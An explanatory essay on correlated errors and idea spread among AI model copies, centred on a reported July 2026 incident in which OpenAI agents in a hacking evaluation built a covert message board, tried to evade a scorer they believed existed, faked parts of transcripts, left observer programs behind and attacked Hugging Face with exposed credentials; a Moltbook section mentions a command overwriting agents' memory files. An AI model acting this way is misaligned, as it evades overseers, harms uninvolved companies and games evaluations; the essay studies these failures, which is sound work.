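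In a mixed population, almost any message will persuade someone. This matters when one adopter is enough to cause harm, for example because it has access to a valuable system. A message that persuades 10% of kinds of mind is practically certain to persuade at least one of 1,000 different minds, but has only a 10% chance of persuading any of 1,000 perfect copies. Diversity is more useful when harm requires a large share of the population to adopt the idea, or when the idea must pass through many minds to reach its target.

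Copying also makes repairs easier. Once a developer finds a message that persuades one copy, it can retrain the model or add a warning to every copy's instructions, without waiting for a new season as a potato farmer must to plant a more resistant variety. A mixed population might need a different remedy for each kind of mind.

Some safeguards that use copies to watch other copies are weaker than they appear. For example, the operator of a large group of agents could keep adding fresh instances, hoping they will notice when older ones have adopted a strange idea. This should help against ideas that take hold only during a long conversation. But it does little against a message that works on a fresh instance, and adding more instances gives that message more places to spread.

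Shared resistance can also keep out good ideas. If something in the model's training leads every copy to dismiss a sound correction, the whole population will go on making the same mistake. In a mixed population, a few minds would probably accept the correction, and the others could see whether it worked.

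## When copies agree: copying, independent invention and shared error

If a hundred copies of a coding agent all believe a software library is unsafe, one of them may have told the rest. Each may instead have reached the belief alone because they all think alike, which is independent invention, or each may have read the same security warning. The copies may sound equally confident in all three cases, but a good warning is a much better reason to avoid the library than one agent's guess.

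### Telling the causes apart

An experimenter can separate these causes by controlling what each copy sees. The table shows which copies would hold the belief in the simplest case.

| Cause | Isolated, no warning | Isolated, with the warning | In contact with believers, no warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy told the rest | No | No | Yes |
| Independent invention | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same evidence | No | Yes | No |

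Real results will be differences in rates, and causes often combine. For example, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside evaluator's report on the OpenAI agents with the message board, describes a false belief the agents held about how a test was scored. According to the report, the belief came from reading one paper, but an agent also passed the belief on in its notes.

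Comparing separate groups can also help show whether agents copied each other. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, had agents with varied personas recommend songs from their titles and lyrics. For each of 13 models, 1,440 agents worked in isolation, while 16 groups of 720 saw how many recommendations each song had received so far. When the researchers split the isolated agents into random halves, both halves gave each song nearly the same share of recommendations. The groups that saw the counts ended up with different favourites from one another. Agreement within groups but not between them is therefore a sign of copying. Agreement between groups is weaker evidence that agents chose independently, because large groups with a shared bias can settle on the same convention every time even though their members influence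 each other.

Timing can rule out copying if a copy had an idea before it had any contact with others. METR mentions that agents had set up another message board about five hours before the main one. If the founder of the main board hadn't come across the earlier one, the founder invented the idea independently.

Software can also record everything that enters an AI agent's context, so an investigator can check whether the agent had read an idea before expressing it. But METR found that agents had faked small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, so these records aren't perfect.

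A shared arbitrary detail is often weaker evidence of copying between copies of the same mind than between people, because the copies often make the same arbitrary choices independently. A mapmaker who finds her invented street on a rival's map knows the rival's street came from hers. In Anthropic's experiment with a shared game project, 18 of 30 agents chose the same branch name. If isolated copies would choose that name 60% of the time, a match multiplies the odds of copying over independent invention by only 1/0.6, or about 1.7. A match on a six-digit number from a random number generator would multiply them by a million. The number has to come from a generator because copies that make one up may well choose the same one.

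### How many opinions a thousand copies are worth

If a mind answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, the odds that its answer is right are 4 to 1. If ten independent minds of this kind agree, the odds rise to 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to 1. If ten perfect copies agree after seeing the same evidence, the odds are still 4 to 1.

Most groups are somewhere in between. Suppose *n* opinions have equally variable errors, with an average correlation of *r* between any two. Correlation multiplies the variance of their average by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*, the same factor as for the number of copies that adopt a message. Dividing *n* by this factor gives the effective number of opinions, which is how many independent ones would have an equally accurate average:

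*m* = *n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*].

A thousand copies with a correlation of 0.5 count as about two independent copies (1,000/500.5). The effective number can't exceed 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation, however many copies are added. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings from one model were equivalent to between one and two independent ratings. For the model whose ratings were most correlated, going from ten ratings to twenty raised the effective number only from 1.116 to 1.123.

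### The same mistakes

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 models to estimate quantities in 529 questions. Each model answered each question about 350 times, with no contact between agents. The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so 30 answers are equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. Averaging the answers of 30 agents typically reduced the error by 1.7%. If the errors on each question had been centred on the right answer, averaging would have reduced the error by 74–79%.

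The copies agreed because each had reached much the same wrong answer on its own, not because they copied one another. After the researchers accounted for a model's average error on each question, the errors of agents in the same team were essentially unrelated.

Discussion made the agents agree more but hardly improved their accuracy. Three rounds of debate reduced the spread of answers within a team by 93% but left the shared error almost unchanged. Agents that revised their answers without seeing anyone else's improved at least as much as those that debated. The models were fairly small and had their reasoning modes turned off, and rough estimation may be an unusually hard case for averaging.

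Models can still repeat the same wrong answer when reasoning is turned on. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested two Qwen3 models, each with reasoning on and off, without changing the weights. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the smaller model on one set of maths problems, the probability rose from 38% to 51%. Wrong answers also became rarer, and the two effects roughly cancelled under a majority vote among a model's answers.

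A model can agree with itself and still be wrong. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) reports a test on difficult science questions in which at least 80% of a model's samples agreed in 77% of cases. The agreed answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. According to Althoubi, shuffling the answer options in Ding's study reduced the majority answer's accuracy from 50% to 29%. Some of the agreement evidently came from a shared preference for certain positions in the list.

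### Do different models help?

Using different models helps, but less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time, while nine independent judges who agreed would have been right 99.99% of the time. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included sentences that people disagreed about, so some of these errors may be defensible readings.

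| Opinions | Average correlation | Effective number | Limit with more of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 estimates, one model (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 0.906 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 30 estimates, different models (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 0.591 | 1.65 | 1.69 |
| 9 judges, seven families (Kohli) | 0.391 | 2.18 | 2.56 |

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models choose the same wrong answer, across more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of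 the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best model.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why adding a model from another family may achieve little. If two models accept false claims with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have a correlation of *r*, the probability that both accept the same false claim is

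*p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)].

When the researchers read the models' verdicts from their internal activity, the correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 between them. If two models each had a 20% error rate, they would both be wrong on 9.8% of false claims at the within-family correlation and 8.2% at the between-family one. Halving both error rates while keeping the correlation at 0.36 would reduce the 9.8% to 4.2%. Using a more accurate checker often reduces shared errors more than using a less closely related one.

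Gorbett and colleagues also show how to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. If two models both accept that *x* is larger than *y*, and both also accept that *x* is smaller than *y*, they must share an error. But this test misses any case where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are then as consistent as they would be if both models knew the right answer.

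### The same ideas

Models also give similar replies to questions without a right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 replies from each of 25 models to 100 open-ended requests, and used another model to score how similar the replies were in meaning. Replies from a single model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases, and averages between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Randomly paired replies scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but those mostly answered different requests, so some of the gap is due to subject matter.

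When asked for a metaphor about time, most models wrote that time is a river, and a smaller group wrote that it is a weaver. Two versions of Qwen, asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth, both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." If two students handed in that same sentence, their teacher would be sure that one had copied the other.

### Judging their own kind

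Shared errors can make a model favour answers from similar models. Kim and colleagues used models as judges, counting another model's answer as right if it matched the judge's own. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. In one of their datasets, other things being equal, two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer 6.6 percentage points more often, and two with the same basic architecture did so 7.6 points more often.

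In an invented example, a judge is wrong on 20% of questions, the model it marks is wrong on 30%, and both are wrong on 15%, so both are right on 65%. If their answers match on 60% of the questions both get wrong, the judge scores the model at 65% + 9% = 74%, when the true figure is 70%. If they match on 90% of those questions, the score is 78.5%. A perfect copy of the judge would score 100% despite being wrong on 20% of questions.

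The judge in this example needn't recognise its own kind or prefer its style. Gorbett and colleagues cite earlier research in which models preferred their own text, and that preference could add to the effect. An experimenter could measure it separately by having a judge choose between two correct answers, one of them its own.

### Information cascades

Agents can also agree because each has good reason to follow the others. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) defines an information cascade as a situation in which an agent's choice doesn't depend on its own private evidence.

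In their simplest model, agents decide one after another whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each has a private clue that is right with probability *p*, and sees the earlier choices but not the clues behind them. The first agent follows its clue. The second agent makes the same choice if its own clue agrees. If its clue disagrees, the evidence is balanced, and it tosses a coin.

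If the first two agents both adopt, the third should adopt even if its own clue is negative, because the first clue was positive and the second probably was. Its choice therefore gives the fourth agent no new information, so the fourth and every later agent are in the same position as the third. If the first two choices differ, they cancel out and the third agent decides as if it were the first. The chance that no cascade has begun after ten agents is less than 0.1%.

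The agents end up making the right choice with probability

*p*(*p* + 1)/[2(1 − *p* + *p*²)].

If each agent's clue is right 70% of the time, a thousand agents that see each other's choices but not each other's clues have about a 75% chance of choosing correctly, little better than one agent alone. If they pooled their clues, they would almost certainly choose correctly.

The song experiment had a similar structure, although songs have no right answer. For all 13 models, when agents saw the songs in order of popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later popularity better than isolated agents' tastes did. In an earlier experiment with people, popularity moved closer to independent taste over time in 15 of 16 groups. The groups of agents showed no consistent shift of this kind. The two experiments are only roughly comparable, because the people listened to the songs and the models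 read lyrics.

More capable models generally followed the counts less. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports the opposite for agents that judged applications in sequence. Large models agreed with each other over 99.9% of the time and almost never corrected an error, while small models agreed about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors. The paper attributes this to cascades, but copies of a large model might have agreed nearly as often without seeing each other's decisions, so the agreement rate alone is weak evidence of cascades.

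### When agents can model one another

Cascades can happen even among agents that understand each other perfectly, as the agents in the 1992 model do. But that understanding stops them from becoming too confident. If each agent's clue is right 70% of the time, an agent that sees a thousand adoptions in a row knows that only the first two were informative. Before considering its own clue, it is about 75% sure that adopting is right, so modest new evidence can change its mind. An agent that mistook every adoption for an independent judgement would be practically certain.

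*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) describes a model in which some agents decide without seeing anyone else's choice. If the other agents know roughly how common these independent agents are, they eventually choose correctly. If they greatly overestimate how common independent choices are, they can become certain of something false. If they greatly overestimate how much others copy, they keep changing their minds.

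Copies should be good at making this estimate, because each can ask what it would have done in another's place. Disagreement between copies is also informative, since the likely reason is chance or something in the other copy's context, and asking what that copy has seen can be useful. But the agents in the song experiment still tended to follow the counts more than people did, even though all the agents in a group shared a model.

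Agents can avoid the cascade in the 1992 model by sharing their evidence as well as their choices. Their beliefs then approach the truth as evidence accumulates, provided that the errors in different pieces of evidence are independent. If copies all misread some kind of evidence in the same way, pooling a thousand of their readings will make them more confident in the same mistake.

### Short messages

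Because copies share a background, one can fill in what another's terse note leaves out, and information theory gives an idea of how short the note can be. A message has to pick out one meaning from those the receiver thinks possible. With an efficient code, a meaning the receiver expects with probability *P* takes about log₂(1/*P*) bits, each equivalent to the answer to a yes-or-no question. A sender needs three bits to convey a plan to a copy that gives it a probability of one in eight, but about ten for a different mind that gives it one in a thousand. Copies can sometimes coordinate without any message, as when Ashery and colleagues' agents overwhelmingly chose "A" from the alphabet before playing any games.

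The OpenAI agents sent each other very compressed messages by creating folders. One agent used a short string of abbreviations to identify itself, say that its task was impossible, name the weakness it was researching and ask another agent for details. Sending messages this way may explain much of their brevity. OpenAI had also launched agents on several models, so the writers and readers may not all have been copies of one another. To test whether copies understand such messages better, researchers could give the same ones to copies of the sender and to other models, and compare how many each understood.

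## The message board used by 1,200 OpenAI agents in July 2026

On 7 July 2026, OpenAI began a new round of ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, with tens of thousands of agents. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone, without the internet. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

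METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of one internal research model. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company had trained this model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. The messages and most of the agents' written reasoning survive, so investigators could trace how individual ideas spread among near-copies.

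### How the board began

Many of the tasks were impossible because the specified weakness offered no way to reach the flag. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board.

The agents could install software from a shared store. One agent noticed that it could create folders there and that other agents were using the same store. Some hours later, after concluding that its task was impossible, it created a folder whose name was a request for ideas. It later called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task.

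Three hours after that first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953, and by the end of 13 July the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board," one agent wrote in its reasoning when it found the others.

The board grew from one agent to 53 in three hours, doubling about every half hour. An epidemic model fits this growth poorly because every agent that listed the store's folders could see the founder's message, and many were already searching the store. Much of the later growth came when OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July.

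The founder wrongly concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time, according to METR's paraphrase of its reasoning. Most of them had seen its message or the replies to it.

About ten hours after the first message, an agent with the same task and a much larger budget arrived. The founder sent it a file of notes, and this successor became the board's main coordinator. While active, it sent about 10% of all assignments. Agents often delegated parts of their work to others, and of 30 agents METR picked at random, nine had received work that could be traced back to the successor, so one copy's priorities reached a large part of the population.

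### The belief about the scorer

Within an hour of the first message, one agent suggested a way to calculate the flag for any task. Another later confirmed that the method gave the right answer. As METR understands it, the agents could have submitted flags calculated this way and received perfect scores.

They held back because they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified weakness. They had good reason to believe this, since their instructions ruled out other approaches and some had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the published version of the test checks how an agent got its flag, but OpenAI's own version, which these agents were taking, did not.

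METR believes attempts to get past this imagined check made up most of the board's activity between the evening of 9 July and the start of the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, these attempts were all "for no improvement on evaluation score".

The belief lasted because the agents had no way to test it. An agent stopped running soon after it submitted its answer, so it couldn't tell the others whether it had passed. Some agents tried to leave behind programs that would report to the board after they stopped, but METR found none that showed whether an answer had passed.

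False beliefs did not last as long when the agents could test them, although the agents were as alike in these cases as in the case of the scorer. An agent's working environment sometimes crashed and returned to an earlier state. An early theory was that a shortage of memory caused the crashes, but it lost support when agents with plenty of memory reported the same problem. Another agent predicted when the next wave of resets would come, and others rejected its theory when the wave did not come.

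An agent new to the board would have found many messages that assumed the scorer was strict, but they relied on the same inference from the same paper. If the agent had checked the paper itself, it would probably have drawn that inference too.

An agent could submit only once, and it lost little by waiting until its budget was nearly gone. So even an agent that thought a strict scorer was unlikely had reason to spend its remaining time looking for a way to get past one.

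### "Poisoned"

Agents called themselves "poisoned" if they had seen the calculated flag for their own task, because they assumed the scorer would look for the flag's first appearance in the transcript and fail even a perfect imitation of an honest solution later on. The word is common in computer security, so several copies could easily have come up with it independently.

Agents used the poisoned label to decide how to treat one another. Some warned newcomers not to look at the flag for their task. Others sought out poisoned agents for risky experiments, reasoning that they had nothing left to lose. When one poisoned agent hesitated over an experiment that would probably ruin its task, another told it there was "NO scoring value loss".

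An agent can be "poisoned" only if a scorer reads the transcripts. The label made the belief in a scorer harder to question, because it presented a guess about OpenAI's software as a fact about each agent. An agent that asked whether it was poisoned had already accepted the guess.

### "zz" and the mailbox

The founder's first message began with "zz", and nearly every later message did too. The tool that agents used to read the store listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, so the prefix put messages at the top. METR suggests the founder may have taken the prefix from "zzhacked", a code project it saw when it first looked through the store.

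Any prefix late in the alphabet would have worked, so the agents seem to have chosen "zz" by chance and then kept it. Once they expected messages to start that way, newcomers had good reason to use it too. These models may easily come up with similar prefixes. On a German wiki that the blogger Simon Willison describes, agents put "ZZZ" on backup pages because a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order.

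The investigators found most of their transcripts by searching for the prefix, so it may look more widely used than it was. However, they also checked the store's other entries, about 18.8 million, and found nothing that looked like deliberate communication.

By the evening of 9 July the list of folders had become very long, and an agent created a mailbox, a folder where others could leave messages for it. The agent announced the mailbox on the board, but nobody ever used it.

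About five hours later, a different agent ran into the same problem and created an inbox. It noted in its reasoning that this was not the existing convention, which is good evidence that it hadn't copied the idea. It told other agents how to use the inbox, and about five hours later another agent with the same task left a message there. The two then exchanged messages through their own inboxes.

The earliest clear case of copying came about eight hours after that second invention. An agent looked at a third agent's new inbox, decided to follow what it called a new convention, and made its own, which eventually held 124 entries. By the end of 13 July, METR's software had counted 19,504 messages that used mailboxes.

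Both inventors had the same problem and thought of much the same solution. The second solution may have succeeded because its inventor had a teammate with a reason to write to it, or through luck.

How a method is presented may also affect whether it spreads. At least three agents seem to have found ways to fake parts of their transcripts before the agent whose method spread did. METR isn't sure why the earlier methods failed to catch on, but the successful one came with documentation and code that others could use immediately. Even copies that could work out a technique themselves save effort when it comes ready to use.

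### HOLD, VETO and signed messages

Agents that shared files and equipment needed ways to avoid undoing one another's work. They began to post HOLD to tell others to wait, GO to let them proceed and VETO to block a proposal. They also named an "owner" for some shared work. The agents already knew what these words meant from the human text they had learned from, so they only had to see that others on the board were using them.

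Some agents treated the rules carefully. In one team, only one agent was supposed to change a shared file. When the file disappeared and its owner didn't answer, a teammate considered whether breaking the rule would be worse than leaving the file missing. It recalled that another agent had waited before acting in a similar emergency, so it announced a countdown, received no veto and restored the file. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

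Other agents followed a rule without serving its purpose. One announced a risky plan and said it would go ahead unless somebody objected, then allowed about 40 seconds for objections. Some ignored the rules altogether. OpenAI quotes a complaint about an agent that had ignored requests to pause even though its programs were blocking other agents' work.

The rules could restrain agents or push them to continue. One agent asked the board for consent to email the owner of a private dataset. Another agent vetoed the email, calling it an attempt to manipulate a real person, and the first agent complied. In another case, an agent stopped because it thought a step would cause unauthorised harm, and another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

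On the morning of 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name. Within about half an hour, a coordinator introduced digital signatures, which let readers check that a message came from the holder of a particular key. Eight agents had published keys within an hour of the first key, and 19 had done so within two and a half hours.

Signing remained limited to a small group of 19 agents, which sent 429 signed messages by the end of the day. Four of them sent more than half of those messages. At least one reader acted on a signed message without checking the signature, so the signature gave that reader no added protection. METR found that a later set of agents rediscovered the board after 13 July and sent many more signed messages.

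### How the attack on Hugging Face spread

On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face login credentials that users had left exposed online, and it shared them on the board. Agents later used the credentials, along with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software, to get into the company's systems.

At first, most agents carried on with other projects. Early on 11 July, one agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose internal data, and another reproduced and posted the result. The share of agents taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%. The higher figure covers 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, so it doesn't simply reflect newcomers who joined in straight away. Some of the 533 took part only briefly.

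METR had AI analysts examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
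| Resetting the target software | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

About 60% of these agents were mainly after the scorer, and about 30% were after solutions or other agents' records. OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on the search for solutions. The two motives are hard to separate because records of other attempts might reveal both the scorer and solutions, and METR's investigators didn't check the classifications in detail. If the figures are roughly right, though, the most common reason these agents attacked a company uninvolved in the scoring was a false belief about a test.

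The sudden rise could reflect new information as well as imitation. An attack on Hugging Face had seemed unlikely to succeed, but after the breakthrough it was the project with the most visible progress. Copies that weigh evidence in the same way could all have switched for that reason, without influencing one another further. Yet some agents did treat others' participation as a reason in itself. One recognised that the attack was outside its task and continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". An experimenter could measure the two effects separately by telling fresh instances about the breakthrough and varying whether they also hear that hundreds of others have joined.

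METR found one agent that refused to take part after deciding the activity was malicious. Others limited what they did. Between three and six considered alerting a human, but none tried. This is what one would expect if most of the agents shared a single disposition, but nobody has run the same test with a mixture of unrelated models for comparison.

### Why the board came back

There was an earlier board before the July one. On 12 May, during training, an agent looking for a missing file left a note in the shared store asking others to upload it. More notes followed, and they grew into a message board. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to agents using the store this way, but decided that the test didn't need to stop. The store broke down under heavy use on 4 July, and OpenAI replaced it on 6 July, which erased the messages.

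Agents were leaving messages in the new store by the afternoon of 8 July, about 19 hours after the first of the agents METR studied started running.

Leftover messages probably don't explain why the idea of a shared board came back. The earlier agents had written notes in files, while the new ones used folder names. The founder's reasoning also shows it working out that folder names could carry messages, hours after it had learned to create folders. It didn't know that other agents had already started another board that day.

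In a large population, some agent will probably have such an idea even if each one is very unlikely to. If each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of thinking to leave a message for the others, the chance that at least one of 30,000 agents does so is 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. The others only have to recognise the message when they see it, and they are well placed to do so because they are copies of its author.

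Training probably strengthened the disposition. The internal model had been in training while the first board existed. OpenAI reviewed the records and found rare cases in which agents had used improvised channels to work together and training had then reinforced this. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks the habit began as an extension of what its models learn from an official collaboration tool.

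A tendency to look for other agents could therefore have survived the wipe in the weights, even though no instance remembered the old board. This can't be the whole explanation, because agents from other companies have also built unsanctioned boards.

On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found code and data that the earlier agents had left in the store, and used them to regain control of the store. The two groups had never exchanged messages.

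To test how much training contributed, someone could run the same tasks with a version of the model from before May, or with one trained without the episodes in which agents used improvised channels. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's call for access to run this kind of experiment, including tests that remove parts of the training data. In this investigation, METR couldn't even question the internal model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident.

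### What the investigators could see

Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1.2 million entries from the main board, most of them fragments of files, and about 1,300 transcripts. To check whether the transcripts were reasonably complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for their authors. They found the exact action that wrote the message in 93 cases and a likely author in six more.

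There is much less evidence about events outside the period from 7 to 13 July. METR saw only one transcript from before the wipe, and its investigation did not cover the events of 19 July. The public depends on OpenAI's own account for both. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from METR's report, and it limited the report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so many of the published thoughts are paraphrases.

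The transcripts came only from agents that had used the board or taken part in the attack. These agents were a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched, and they tended to have impossible tasks and a lot of time to think. The figure of over 90% is therefore weak evidence of what a typical copy would do.

The investigators could read only a fraction of the material themselves, so they relied on AI analysts running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The analysts produced well over a thousand pages. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* reports that one researcher jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation".

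METR found that the analysts made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. The analysts may have made the agents seem better organised or better intentioned than they were. METR also worried that reading so much about agents working together against the rules could make the analysts more likely to do the same. It noticed no analyst lying, but wasn't confident it would have caught one.

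These problems mostly affect claims about the agents' motives and about whether one agent got an idea from another, because those depend much more on the analysts' interpretation than message counts and the times when agents published keys, which come from the board itself.

### The "death cult"

Some commentators have called the agents a death cult because of the experiments in which agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. One volunteer had to accept "permadeath" before it could go ahead. Another reasoned, "We should obey collective." Recruiters looked for agents whose budgets were running out and sometimes put considerable pressure on them.

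For these agents, "death" meant the end of a run that was going to end anyway, and usually a failed task. Many volunteers thought they were poisoned and would fail regardless. One that still had a very large budget wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." If such an agent gave itself a 5% chance of passing, and expected an experiment to raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each, sacrificing itself would lose 0.05 expected passes and gain three.

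An agent would act on that calculation only if it cared whether the others passed. METR found many signs that agents did care, or at least reasoned as if they did, and very few attempts to benefit from others' work without contributing. *How on earth did OpenAI train a model that is more loyal*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, instead portrays the agents as fixated on satisfying their grader. This explains the cheating well, but it explains the sacrifices only when combined with the "poisoned" label, from which an agent learned that its own grade was already lost.

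The word "cult" partly fits. The agents shared a false doctrine that they couldn't test, used special terms for members' standing, and held one another to promises of sacrifice. But they also argued, bargained and backed out. One agent was the first to propose leaving programs behind to observe the scorer, but it removed its own just before submitting because it judged the risk to its task too high.

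The agents also did not value sacrifice for its own sake. When one volunteer tried to trigger a reset and never reported back, the others waited about ten minutes, decided the loss was permanent and told everyone not to repeat the test.

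## Social networks and simulated societies of agents

The OpenAI agents that shared a message board in July 2026 ran mostly on one model and had very similar tasks. On more open networks, agents run on different models and have different owners, and people often take part too. Ideas can reach more agents there, but it is harder to tell whether the agents spread an idea themselves.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Agents post in topic-based communities called submolts, and comment and vote on each other's posts. Each agent has a human owner, who can give it a persona in its SOUL.md file. A scheduled "heartbeat" typically wakes the agent every four hours or more to browse the site and decide whether to post. The site supplies a SKILL.md file with instructions and suggestions for what to write about.

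In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) analysed 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from Moltbook's first eight months. About 185,000 of the 1.5 million registered agents (12%) had posted or commented. Weekly active agents peaked at nearly 124,000 during the launch and later fell by more than 90%. Meta acquired the site in March, according to a Reuters story cited in *Form Without Function* (2026).

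Owners of Moltbook agents can choose any model, so the agents are not all copies of one mind. But many share a model, and Papadopoulos and colleagues think the vast majority of autonomous agents probably have persona files similar to OpenClaw's default. The public archives don't record which model each agent uses, so researchers can't compare how ideas spread among copies with how they spread among agents on different models.

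Agents on Moltbook behave in some ways like people on social media. A few posts attract a large share of the comments, and a ten-hour-old post gets new comments at roughly a tenth the rate of a one-hour-old post. The forum's design could produce much of this resemblance regardless of who used it, because a feed that ranks posts by votes gives popular posts more readers. One difference is that a Moltbook post with ten times as many comments has only about six times as many upvotes, compared with about ten times as many on Reddit.

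Reply chains on Moltbook hardly lengthen as discussions grow. Among posts with at least 25 comments, the longest chain is typically three comments long, even when the discussion is much larger. Ideas on the site therefore seldom pass through many successive replies, as they would in a transmission chain. They are more likely to spread because many agents read the same post.

### Crustafarianism

On 29 January, an agent announced, "The Church of Molt is open. 63 Prophet seats remain." Its religion, Crustafarianism, compares consciousness to a crab molting its shell. According to *Agents in the Wild* (2026), it has five tenets and a doctrine that memory survives through backups of SOUL.md. The study covered 27,269 agents and found only 153 posts and 51 subscribers for the religion, although it had made news around the world.

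The agents already had material for much of the doctrine. The site's name suggests molting, and agents depend on files to preserve their memories when their context is wiped. Their training text also covered many religions, including parodies. *Agents in the Wild* leaves open whether the agents shared a belief or reproduced patterns from that text. To test how much the doctrine depended on contact between agents, a researcher could give isolated instances the same files and ask them to invent a religion. If many also came up with molting and sacred backups, agents on Moltbook could have arrived at the doctrine without copying it from one another.

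Papadopoulos and colleagues found that one agent wrote most of the posts about Crustafarianism. Other agents joined in, and some carried on for a while after that agent slowed down. Some posts included a command that would replace an agent's SOUL.md and memory with the church's text. The command could have spread the religion without persuading anyone, but fewer than ten posts containing it came from other agents. Some followers may also have joined because their owners read about the religion online and told them to.

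### How much was human-driven?

Researchers at Wiz, a security company, discovered that Moltbook had left its database open. They found in the data that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. People could also post directly under an agent's name.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to identify human involvement from the timing of posts. An agent on a heartbeat should post at regular intervals, while a person may prompt it at any time. Li calculated each agent's coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts divided by the average gap. Li classified agents with values below 0.5 as autonomous and those with values above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest fell in between.

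The method probably misses many autonomous agents, because an agent can wake regularly and still post irregularly. If it posts on a random share *q* of its wakings, its coefficient is

√(1 − *q*).

An agent that posts a quarter of the times it wakes would score 0.87, too high to count as autonomous. It would have to post more than three-quarters of the time to score below 0.5. A single long gap can also raise the score sharply. Moltbook shut down for about 44 hours at the start of February after the security breach. An agent that posted 20 times at four-hour intervals, except for one 44-hour gap, would score about 1.5 and count as human-influenced unless the calculation excluded that gap.

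Li used the shutdown to check the method, since owners had to reconnect their agents afterwards. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this to mean that agents with closely involved owners returned first. But Li also reports that the share of agents with regular timing rose from 9.2% before the shutdown to 47.9% in the days after it. Li's explanation for this rise, that heartbeat agents resumed before human operators did, is hard to reconcile with the first explanation.

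Li then looked for the first post on each of six themes that had attracted attention and measured how much rarer each theme became after the shutdown.

| Theme | Timing of the first poster | Fall in the theme's share of posts |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold |
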